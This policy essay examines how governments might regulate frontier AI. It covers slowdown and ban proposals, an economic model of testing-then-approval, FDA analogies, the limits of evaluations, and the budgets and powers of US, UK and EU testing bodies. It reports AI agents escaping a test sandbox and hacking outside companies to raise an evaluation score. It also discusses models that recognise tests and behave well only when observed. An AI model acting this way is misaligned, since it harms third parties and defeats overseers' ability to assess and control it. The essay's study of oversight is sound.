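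A rule of choosing only low-regret measures can exclude precautions that are worth their cost. Waiting is the better decision in the worked example, but the rule could exclude it because it sacrifices $20 million of expected benefit in the first year, which is expensive if the model turns out to be safe. A longer US lead might also make China less willing to cooperate, and cooperation is another of the paper's aims.

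### Slow the frontier

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. They feared that competition, together with AI that speeds up AI research, would make progress too fast to manage. A week before the statement, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

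The signatories wanted the option of slowing down. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for using that option, citing AI's growing role in building better AI and the attack by OpenAI's agents. He wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make models reliably follow human intentions. In November, he raised the possibility of waiting 60 to 90 days before letting a powerful new model help develop its successor.

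Amodei did not sign a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports him as saying that models at that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. His argument is reasonable if the purpose of a pause is to learn, because researchers in 2023 could not have tested agents that did not exist yet. Delay has more option value now that they can study models that misbehave.

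Delay also postpones benefits. About 62 million people die each year. If faster AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay means about 6 million more deaths, or 0.08% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.08 percentage points. If AI would have prevented every death, the threshold is 0.8 points. A total risk of 10% would justify the delay if the extra year removed a small part of it, but anyone who puts the risk below 0.01% should reject the delay. Nobody has measured how much risk a year of safety research removes, so Amodei's expectation of a large reduction is an informed guess.

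Many opponents are more worried about losing ground to China. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times portrayed Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Opponents who fear losing ground are in effect claiming that falling behind is also hard to reverse. In the worked example, waiting is better by $40 million, so it remains the right choice unless the ground lost to rivals is worth more than that. How long the United States could safely slow down alone therefore depends on how far ahead it is. Alberto argues that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead, but that would not justify an open-ended slowdown.

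In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but does not want the AI industry to police itself. Anthropic was ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down.

### Ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place, according to Common Dreams. Sanders compared the industry to a driver speeding toward a cliff, who needs to stop the car rather than slow down.

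The case for a ban is that if nobody can control an AI more capable than people, the first conclusive evidence of this may be the disaster itself. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that approving models one at a time is bound to fail, because scientists cannot reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. If both premises hold, a ban keeps the more valuable option open, since a later Congress could repeal it but nobody could undo a loss of control.

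Amodei replies that a pause or ban is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and the world would lose its benefits. Winter and Bullock add that development abroad would almost certainly continue, so restricting it in democracies might not reduce the long-run danger. An international ban would partly address this objection, but they see no realistic chance of one soon. Lawmakers would also have to define "superintelligent". AI is already superhuman at many aspects of software development, according to Fist and colleagues. A definition based on single skills might therefore outlaw existing products, and one that requires superiority at everything might apply too late.

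### Did the evidence come in time?

Amodei himself waited for evidence before calling for stricter rules. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures, but did not push for the government to have the power to block models. Amodei later explained that the dangers were still too vague, and that detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing and for the government to be able to block unsafe models. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose release Anthropic had limited because of its hacking skill.

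Events partly support the decision to wait. Amodei says the dangers of biological weapons and of AI acting on its own were clear in 2023 and 2024, but hacking was the danger that changed the debate in 2026. California's 2025 law covers hacking only in part, and a stricter law from the same period might have had the same gap. But lawmakers would not have had to predict which danger would come first if they had let an agency test models and delay any that seemed severely dangerous.

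Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's abilities before offering the model to the public, so the evidence came in time for the decision about its release. But this depended on the company choosing to hold back its own product. The evidence came late for legislation. Amodei worried in June that the first government actions were at least a year behind the technology, and in December federal officials still had no statutory power to refuse a release. His critics doubt that a lack of evidence was the only obstacle. Charlie Bullock, co-author of *Radical Optionality*, points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted by the end of November would have let the government block models only in narrow circumstances.

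What seemed necessary also kept changing as new evidence arrived. In June Amodei warned against getting ahead of the dangers already emerging, and by September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. A legislature that waits to be persuaded at each step will struggle to keep up. It could instead decide in advance which test results would trigger which restrictions, as Fist and colleagues suggest for automated research. Someone in government would then have to be able to interpret the results.

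## The argument that regulators know too little to judge

Many sceptics doubt that officials could interpret such results, or weigh a danger against benefits they cannot see. Their argument runs as follows:

- The knowledge needed to judge a technology belongs to the people who build and use it.
- Officials cannot collect that knowledge, so even a clever tax or rule will rest on guesses.
- Officials who guess will lean towards caution, because the public blames them for disasters but not for delays.
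- Developers know their own models best, so they should decide.

### Scattered knowledge and secret knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the knowledge needed is about temporary local circumstances. A shipper knows which vessels are about to sail half-empty, and an estate agent knows of an opportunity that will be gone next week. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a planner, because statisticians must combine things that differ in location and quality. Prices convey it better, because when tin becomes scarce its price rises, and users everywhere economize on it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

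Hayek criticized the planning of a whole economy. Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2021), a post on an economics blog, extends his argument to industrial policy and even to a handful of tariffs. It argues that anyone who wants officials to improve on the market must explain how those officials will get the knowledge to do it.

The argument applies well to the benefits of AI. No official could list what researchers would do with the imagined model that finds software flaws, and neither could its developer, because the researchers themselves will find out only by using it. A company that withholds a model is also making a central decision about uses it cannot foresee, so Hayek's reasoning supports letting many people try a model more than it supports relying on the developer's judgement.

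This argument works poorly for the harms of AI. A price reflects only the costs that the buyer or seller has to pay. Buyers of tin pay for its scarcity, but the subscription price of an AI model doesn't include the losses of a hospital that attackers use the model to shut down.

Technical knowledge of frontier models is concentrated in a few companies, which hold the test results, training methods and incident logs. Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although choosing the experts is difficult. Economists call the companies' advantage private information, and governments have familiar ways to reduce it, such as requiring disclosure, inspecting records, running their own tests and punishing false reports. These powers would not have helped Hayek's planner, who needed small facts from millions of people, but a government can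 use them to demand major facts from six companies.

Some knowledge of the harms is local, however. A hospital's staff know better than any official which of its machines run old software. Defenders like them can use this knowledge if they get early access to a model that finds software flaws, and nobody has to gather it centrally.

### When a regulator cannot see what the developer believes

Even if a government demands a company's files, it cannot see what the company's managers really expect to happen. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) studied the consequences of this limit in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

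The standard remedy when a company harms others is a Pigouvian tax, which charges the company for the damage. The tax is attractive because officials don't have to judge each product. The company compares its revenue with the tax and decides for itself. Guerreiro and his co-authors asked whether the tax still works when the developer and the regulator disagree about the danger.

In their model, a developer can sell an AI system to some or all of N identical people, in two periods. Each person's use does a little harm to everybody, and nobody knows how much. A full release is good for society if

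v ≥ (N + χ) × h

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | Benefit to each user, after subtracting any harm to that user |
| N | Number of people |
| h | Harm that one person's use is expected to do to each person, on the regulator's estimate |
| χ | The developer's own exposure: 1 if it suffers like anyone else, 0 if it does not suffer |

An untaxed developer releases whenever v is at least χ times its own estimate of h, so it ignores the harm to the other N people. The economists also assume that developers are at least as optimistic as the regulator.

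A hypothetical example shows where the taxes go wrong. Suppose a model would bring in $100 million of sales but might cause $500 million of damage to other people. The regulator puts the chance of damage at 30%, and the developer at 10%. On the regulator's estimate, the expected damage is $150 million, more than the sales, so the developer should not release the model to everyone yet.

One option is to tax damage after it happens. The developer puts the chance of $500 million in damage at 10%, so it expects to pay $50 million and goes ahead. This tax would have worked if both sides had put the chance at 30% and the developer could pay. If the law limits the developer's liability to its $100 million of sales, it expects to pay only $30 million even if it accepts the 30% estimate.

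The regulator could instead charge the expected damage in advance. A bill of $150 million stops the full release whatever the developer believes. But the tax leads the developer to choose the wrong number of people for the limited test that comes first. More testers make the test more likely to reveal the truth, but each adds to the expected harm. The regulator puts the chance that the test will clear the model for a profitable release at 70%, and the developer puts it at 90%, so the developer values the test more and wants a bigger one. If it takes four times as many testers to double the chance of an answer, the developer's test will be about 65% larger than the regulator thinks best.

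A surcharge on testing could correct this, but it would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, so every developer would claim to be as worried as the regulator.

Guerreiro and his co-authors propose a rule with two stages:

1. The regulator compares expected benefits and harms on its own estimates. If the benefits are larger, it allows full release. If not, it limits how many people may try the system.
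2. Once the results of the test are public, the regulator either allows general release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

The regulator never has to find out what the developer believes, because a developer that is at least as optimistic as the regulator will use the whole quota. Within the model, the options compare as follows:

| Situation | Tax on actual harm | Tax on expected harm | Limited test, then approval |
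|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides agree about the risk | Works | Works | Works |
| Developer is more optimistic, and its beliefs are private | Too much release | Right final decision, wrong size of test | Works |
| Both sides agree, but liability is limited to revenue | Fails | Right final decision, wrong size of test | Works |

The economists acknowledge that a tax confiscating the revenue of any developer who exceeds the quota would achieve the same result. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that AI taxes can serve other purposes, such as paying for oversight, and that the best case is for narrow taxes on specific harms. An earlier version of the model led to a different recommendation. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo (2023) found that neither testing nor approval was enough alone, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best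 outcome. The precise ranking of policies evidently depends on modelling choices.

Sceptics have a better objection: the economists measure success by the regulator's own beliefs. If the true chance of damage is 5%, the expected damage is only $25 million, and the regulator who feared 30% has wrongly delayed a good product. An informative test would limit the harm from that mistake, because a good result leads to release. But trusted partners who try a flaw-finding model for three months will reveal little about what criminals would do with it.

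The regulator must also know v, the benefit to users. In the model this is easy, because users are identical and the developer charges them exactly what the system is worth to them, so the regulator can infer the benefit from sales. Real users differ and often gain more than they pay, so Hayek's problem also applies to measuring the benefit.

If a first release cannot be undone, there is no testing stage, and the regulator must use its current beliefs to decide whether to allow the system. A developer that wants to publish a model for download can avoid this problem by testing the model on its own servers first. The analysis also includes only one developer, as Choi and colleagues point out, so no rival gains customers during the test.

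The sceptics' conclusion depends heavily on whether developers know facts that officials lack or the two sides honestly disagree. Guerreiro and his co-authors see the limited test as a way to produce knowledge that neither side has. Where developers do know much more than officials, and courts can make them pay for damage, they find that taxes on actual harm work well. A developer's superior knowledge is therefore a reason to make it bear the consequences of its decisions, rather than let it decide while others bear them.

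### Do regulators fear the wrong mistake?

Even a well-informed official may have a motive to be too cautious, since missed dangers are more visible than false alarms. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market foundation FEE, makes this complaint about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), saying that people who die because the agency rejected a good drug are buried in an "invisible graveyard".

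Drug approval is a good place to test this claim, because officials have done it for decades and researchers have measured both errors. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, looked at the usual statistical standard, under which an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. They calculated which standard would do least harm to patients, given how deadly each disease is:

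| Disease | Best chance of passing an ineffective drug |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |
| Usual standard for all of them | 2.5% |

For a patient who will soon die of pancreatic cancer, missing a drug that works is far worse than taking one that does not. The usual standard is much too strict for such patients, as the sceptics would expect, but it is too lax for prostate cancer. These results suggest that the agency applies one convention to very different diseases, since a general bias towards caution could not explain both. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the convention to manufacturing.

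Since 1992 drug makers have paid fees to the FDA, which in return promises quicker decisions. Philipson and Sun estimated that the faster reviews were worth $18 billion to $31 billion to society, and that the loss of safety cost at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit exceeds the highest estimate of the cost, so the agency was probably too slow before the fees.

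Haste may also have caused mistakes. Daniel Carpenter of Harvard compared drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines with other drugs. In his corrected figures, 15% of the 88 deadline drugs (about 13) later had severe safety problems, against 5% of the 226 others (about 11), according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He had first reported 14% and 3%, but the FDA pointed out errors. With so few cases, reclassifying a handful could change the result. When Carpenter and others returned to the question in 2012, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained errors, and that the link was not statistically significant once they corrected these and allowed for other causes. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Carpenter was defending his own finding and Nardinelli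 was an FDA economist.

Other fast routes similarly trade safety for benefit. Drugs given priority review were twice as likely to need label changes later, according to *Special FDA designations for drug development*. But uses approved this way also gave the median patient 0.175 extra years of healthy life, or about 64 days, compared with less than three days for those that went through standard review. The FDA gives priority to promising drugs, so speed did not cause the larger gain.

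*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, on preliminary signs of benefit. The FDA later took safety actions on 36 of them. Most of these actions were new warnings, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. The study had no comparison group of cancer drugs approved the usual way, so it cannot show how much of this was due to early approval.

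The drug record supports a modest version of the sceptics' claim. The FDA was probably too slow before 1992, but it sped up when Congress changed its incentives, and may then have moved too fast. Regulators do tend to be too cautious, but lawmakers can counteract this.

Regulators' incentive to be overcautious may also be weaker for AI. They can be blamed for missing a danger only if someone traces the harm to its source, and attackers seldom reveal which model they used. The losses from a false alarm would also be easier to see, because a large developer whose model is blocked can complain to Congress, its investors and the press.

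### Developers do not know either

The sceptics conclude that the decision should go to the developer, who knows the model best. The developer has seen the training, the internal tests and the early failures, but may still not know enough to judge the risks. In an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called some long-term risks hard to imagine precisely and said the only way to address them was to "ship product and learn". He was defending release under uncertainty, and so acknowledging that the developer is uncertain about those risks.

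*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews how organizations identify and control the risks of frontier models, and finds no stable scientific consensus, partly because the technology changes so fast. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Guerreiro and his co-authors note that insurers, whose business is pricing risk, have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies.

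Developers have already had to decide whether to release models without knowing how dangerous they were. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out, from pre-release tests, that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added safeguards and released the models. This may have been the right choice, but it required them to judge how much risk was acceptable, which tests alone could not determine.

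### What a test result can show

If neither side knows, both depend on evaluations, which give much better evidence of danger than of safety. A test in which a model breaks into a well-defended computer shows that it can, but a failed attempt shows only that it failed with those instructions, tools and amount of time. AI abilities are also uneven, so success or failure at one task is a poor guide to the next. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems can answer expert-level science questions but have trouble counting the objects in a picture.

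Repeated trials can measure how often a model misbehaves, but ruling out very rare failures takes a very large number of them. Suppose testers run 3,000 trials and see no dangerous behaviour. If the trials resemble real use, the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Over 10 million uses, that still allows for up to about 10,000 dangerous acts.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as elsewhere. This assumption is becoming less safe as models get better at telling the two apart. Suppose the model recognizes nine trials in ten and always behaves well in those. Only 300 of the 3,000 trials are then informative, and the rate consistent with a perfect record rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the model recognizes every trial, the perfect record is no evidence of how it behaves in use. To fix this, testers need trials that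 the model cannot distinguish from real work, or evidence from real work itself, rather than more trials of the same kind.

Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, create another difficulty. A tester can often grade a chatbot by reading its answer, but an agent may reach a good answer by unacceptable means. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face for a better score on a hacking evaluation ran code on dozens of the company's servers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). A grader who looked only at the final score could have recorded a success. The score would also have been a poor measure of the skill the test was meant to assess, although the break-in revealed a more alarming skill.

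Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and give a failing grade to an agent that found a serious flaw but ran out of time to use it. To avoid both mistakes, they must examine what an agent did at each step, including the commands it ran and the messages it exchanged with other agents. For a long task this is a lot of material, and much of it is on the developer's computers.

Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the OpenAI incident and produced a 91-page report. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law said at a Broadband Breakfast panel that the groups worked without pay and without all the relevant files. As a result, he said, nobody outside the company knows how far the intrusion reached into OpenAI's own systems.

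## Regulatory capacity: skill, money, access and authority

Regulatory capacity consists of expert staff, money and computing power, access to unreleased models, legal authority, and independence. A public agency with the right legal powers could have demanded the files that METR and Redwood Research did not get, but it would also have needed people who could interpret them, computers to repeat the tests, and the freedom to publish what it found.

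Three public bodies do most of this work in the United States and Europe: CAISI, AISI and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

### One missing part is enough

Suppose an agency is examining the imagined model that is very good at finding software flaws. Lacking any one part of capacity could defeat it:

| Missing part | How the agency fails |
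|---|---|
| Expert staff | It receives the developer's test logs, but nobody notices that the model recognized the tests |
| Money and computing power | It gives the model too few attempts and wrongly concludes that it can't break in |
| Access | It first sees the model on the day attackers do |
| Legal authority | It finds the danger, and the developer releases the model anyway |
| Independence | It finds the danger, and its superiors keep the report secret |

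Having more of one part of regulatory capacity rarely makes up for lacking another. A bigger budget won't help testers whose superiors suppress their findings, and the power to ban models is of little use to officials who can't tell which ones to ban.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety in the US, has most of the capacities a regulator needs. It crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). CAISI can run the equivalent of crash tests on AI, but it can't set binding standards.

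The computing power needed to test AI models is an easily overlooked expense. In July 2026 AISI warned that cheap tests can make a model look less dangerous at hacking than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose, as an invented example, that a model breaks into a test network on 5% of its attempts, and each attempt uses $2,000 of computing. Testers who can afford only ten attempts have a 40% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. With 100 attempts the chance is over 99%, but the test costs $200,000. Fifty tests of that size would cost $10 million, which is as much as Congress gives CAISI in a year.

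### Comparing the budgets

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* therefore puts its funding for the year at about $15 million.

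The AI Security Institute gives its own funding as £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. Published comparisons of the two budgets differ because they count different things:

| Basis of the comparison | US centre | AISI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation only | $10 million | $88 million | 8.8 to 1 |
| Appropriation plus half of the loan | $15 million | $88 million | 5.9 to 1 |

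The Associated Press used only the $10 million and put the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer included the loan and wrote that AISI has almost six times the centre's funding. Including the loan gives a better idea of what the centre can spend this year. But a loan that runs out after two years is a poor way to pay for permanent staff, so the $10 million is a better guide to what the centre can plan on.

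AISI also has priority access to national supercomputing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. It shares them with other researchers, and the £1.5 billion is not part of its budget.

The gap is likely to grow. In June 2025 the British government assigned AISI £240 million from a multi-year settlement, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October 2026 it announced another £120 million, equal to nearly two years of AISI's current funding, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports. In Washington, Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to put the US centre into law, told a hearing that the centre needs close to $100 million a year. That is slightly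 more than AISI's current yearly budget.

The two bodies differ less in published output than in budget. AISI's parent department, DSIT (2026), reported in July that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. CAISI had done 40 or more evaluations by May. But one figure counts models and the other counts evaluations, and an evaluation can be anything from a short test to months of work.

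For Europe, the figure to compare with these two would be how much the EU AI Office spends on technical work with frontier models. Its whole budget would not be comparable, because the office does much more than test models. It also checks that developers respect copyright and supervises the AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

### Competing with industry for staff

People who can test frontier models could usually earn more by building them. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House science committee in July 2026 that this makes it hard to recruit testers. He wants to attract them for temporary government "tours of duty", which he said would take more resources.

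Tours of duty bring in people who know how developers currently work and might never accept a permanent government job. But if each tour lasts two years, half of the staff leaves every year, taking their experience with them. Testers who hope to return to a developer may also hesitate to anger it.

Britain has tried paying more. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* lists an AISI job that offered up to £145,000, with a base salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. The allowance, more than half of the total, was an exception to the normal salary, and the job sat outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists. Applicants also needed a security clearance that requires at least two years of UK residence, which rules out many of the researchers in California whom AISI might want.

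This approach requires a budget like AISI's. DSIT says AISI has over 100 technical staff. Paying 100 people £145,000 each would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of AISI's yearly funding. The same payroll would cost CAISI about $19 million, more than its total funding this year.

Some senior people from AI companies have joined government despite the lower pay. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on model alignment, is head of AI safety at CAISI, the US centre. Transformer writes that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, though AISI has more than three times as many staff.

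CAISSI has had more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman became acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Raman also runs NIST, the much larger standards agency that the centre is part of. In November the centre still had no permanent director. Skilled testers can keep working without one, but they have no dedicated leader to negotiate with developers, defend the budget or take a finding to a cabinet secretary.

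### Access by agreement or by law

Developers give AISI and CAISI early access to their models voluntarily. The British government told Parliament that AISI has this access because developers respect it, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. AISI says that its work with companies gives it privileged knowledge of how they develop their models. A developer may share more with a tester that can't punish it, much as a pilot may report a mistake more readily to a safety researcher than to the authority that issues licences.

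But a developer can withdraw access it has volunteered, and a tester that relies on the developer's goodwill has a reason to avoid offending it. Private evaluators face the same problem. The Associated Press notes that Anthropic and OpenAI promote the work of independent evaluation firms but can limit the firms' access or stop using them.

The AI Office has legal powers instead. Besides fining developers and restricting their models, it can demand technical documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The three bodies therefore have quite different strengths:

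| Part of capacity | CAISSI | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $15 million this year, a third of it from a loan | £66 million a year | Not comparable, because of its wider duties |
| Expert staff | Highly regarded, but under a third of AISI's headcount | Over 100 technical staff | Own officials, with an outside scientific panel |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | By law |
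| Authority over developers | None | None | Can order corrections, fine developers and restrict models |
| Position in government | Commerce Department | Science and technology department | European Commission |

None of the three is independent of politicians, and all belong to institutions that want the AI industry to grow. Transformer points out that the Commerce Department's mission is to create conditions for economic growth, which could conflict with the centre's concern for safety. The first priority of AISI's department is growth and prosperity. The European Commission is trying to spread AI through European industry while also regulating the companies that supply it.

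In Britain, the government also depends on the companies' products. A new biosecurity initiative will cost the government £165 million and receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. Officials who need the companies' models for their own work may find it harder to restrict those models.

### Findings that nobody can read

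Independence matters most when a result is unwelcome. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of models. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the centre was still not publishing them.

The centre can continue to send its results to officials and developers, but unless it also publishes them, hospitals and banks can't use them and outside researchers can't point out mistakes in the tests. Some findings must stay secret, since a report that explains how to get round a model's safeguards would help attackers. That risk is a reason to leave out details or delay publication until the developer has fixed the flaw, but a much weaker reason to publish nothing.

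The centre also moved closer to the president's staff. In October, news reports said the administration planned to transfer three senior officials from the centre to the White House. A White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press said in November that the centre's officials had been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will politicize the findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both are possible, because an adviser in the White House is more likely to be heard but less free to contradict the president in public.

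AISI still publishes, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on evaluations of more than 30 systems. But the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that AISI took almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, and then proposed a date when members were away.

### What the EU has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, and Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, to August 24. There were two sets:

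- Questions about safety went to an undisclosed number of companies, including developers of some of the most advanced models. They covered security, independent outside evaluations, and how the companies monitor their models after release.
- Questions about training data and copyright went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their data nor joined informal talks with the office.

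A company that answers incorrectly or misleadingly risks a fine. This partly addresses the problem of private information, since lying to a regulator becomes more expensive than lying to a voluntary tester. But the fine deters lying only if somebody can detect it. If the answers are not good enough, the office can evaluate a model itself, which requires skilled testers and computing power.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, so the Commission was still collecting basic facts four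 months later.

Some of the delay was unavoidable, because the office had no enforcement powers when OpenAI disclosed the attack. The office also chose to start gently. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that an official said it would maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission was also under pressure from President Trump, who had threatened the EU over a fine against Google under a different law.

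It makes sense for a new regulator to ask questions first, because it can lose in court if it acts on poor evidence. However, the signatories of an open letter, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the Commission to be ready to run its own evaluations, impose fines and remove models from the market. They argue that the act's most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, so the EU must build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. Without that capacity, the office will be unable to detect violations that it has strong powers to punish.

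### Strengths and weaknesses in 24 countries

The three bodies are not typical, because many countries have much less. For the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, researchers used public documents to examine how well 24 countries were prepared for the risks of frontier AI. They gave each country one of five grades on 22 indicators. The table shows how often countries got one of the top two grades, which the researchers take to mean "relatively stable arrangements":

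| Area | Share in the top two grades | Weakest indicator, and countries in the top two grades |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organization | 51% | Resources and ability to implement policy (7 of 24) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Sharing risk information and holding joint exercises (7) |
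| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Reducing risks and controlling deployment (5) |
| Accountability, including for agents and open models | 27% | Governing data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

Governments have found it easier to write standards and set up committees than to test models, check companies' claims or stop a deployment. Of the 24 countries assessed, 16 scored well on setting standards but only five on controlling deployment. Even in the strongest area, governments are weak on the resources and ability needed to carry out policy.

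China is one of eight upper-middle-income countries in the sample. As a group, these countries had made progress on institutions and on monitoring and response, but they needed to improve accountability and international coordination, and overall they were well behind the high-income countries. The group result is a poor guide to China, because the other seven include countries as different as Brazil, Thailand and South Africa, and China has far more AI developers to regulate than most of them. China has also issued specific rules on generative AI services, the labelling of AI-generated content, human-like chatbots, and agents.

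Most of the study's writing group works at Chinese institutions, and the contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. One of the study's two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, chairs the scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act.

A more important limit is that the method records only whether an arrangement exists, not how large or effective it is. A country gets credit for publishing a dedicated AI governance budget, whether that budget is $10 million or £66 million. A safety report published at any time since January 2024 also counts, so the halt to CAISSI's publications in June 2026 need not lower the US grade. The grades are more useful for finding missing arrangements than for judging whether a country could stop a dangerous release.

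### Is expert advice enough?

An opinion article in Mint argued that when AI executives ask governments for help regulating their risky systems, Britain can point to AISI. There is some evidence that AISI makes a difference. Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and test results. According to Transformer, the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several flaws that AISI found and none that the US centre found.

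This is good evidence that AISI's testers are skilled and that developers listen to them. It is weaker evidence that the US centre found nothing, because developers write the cards and may have left out findings the centre gave them. A developer usually wants to fix a weakness in its safeguards before customers or journalists discover it, so the cards also can't show whether it would follow AISI's advice when doing so would lose it money. Advice to postpone a profitable release by three months would be a much harder test of AISI's influence.

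Industry support for AISI is ambiguous for the same reason. The technology trade association techUK had asked the government to give AISI more money and welcomed the extra £120 million. Its members may value AISI's expertise, prefer a watchdog that can't give them orders, or quite possibly both.

The United States offers some support for the view that advice changes little, since federal officials are as free as developers to ignore CAISI's findings. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, used its legal authority to act against two Anthropic models. CAISI had apparently tested one of them days earlier, but its evaluation seems to have had little influence on the decision.

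Britain tries to make that connection without giving AISI powers of its own. Ministers say its findings will inform existing regulators, according to Westminster Brief, and AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre. This can help a regulator decide how a bank or hospital may use a model, but it helps less with the model's release, which no British regulator has the power to block.

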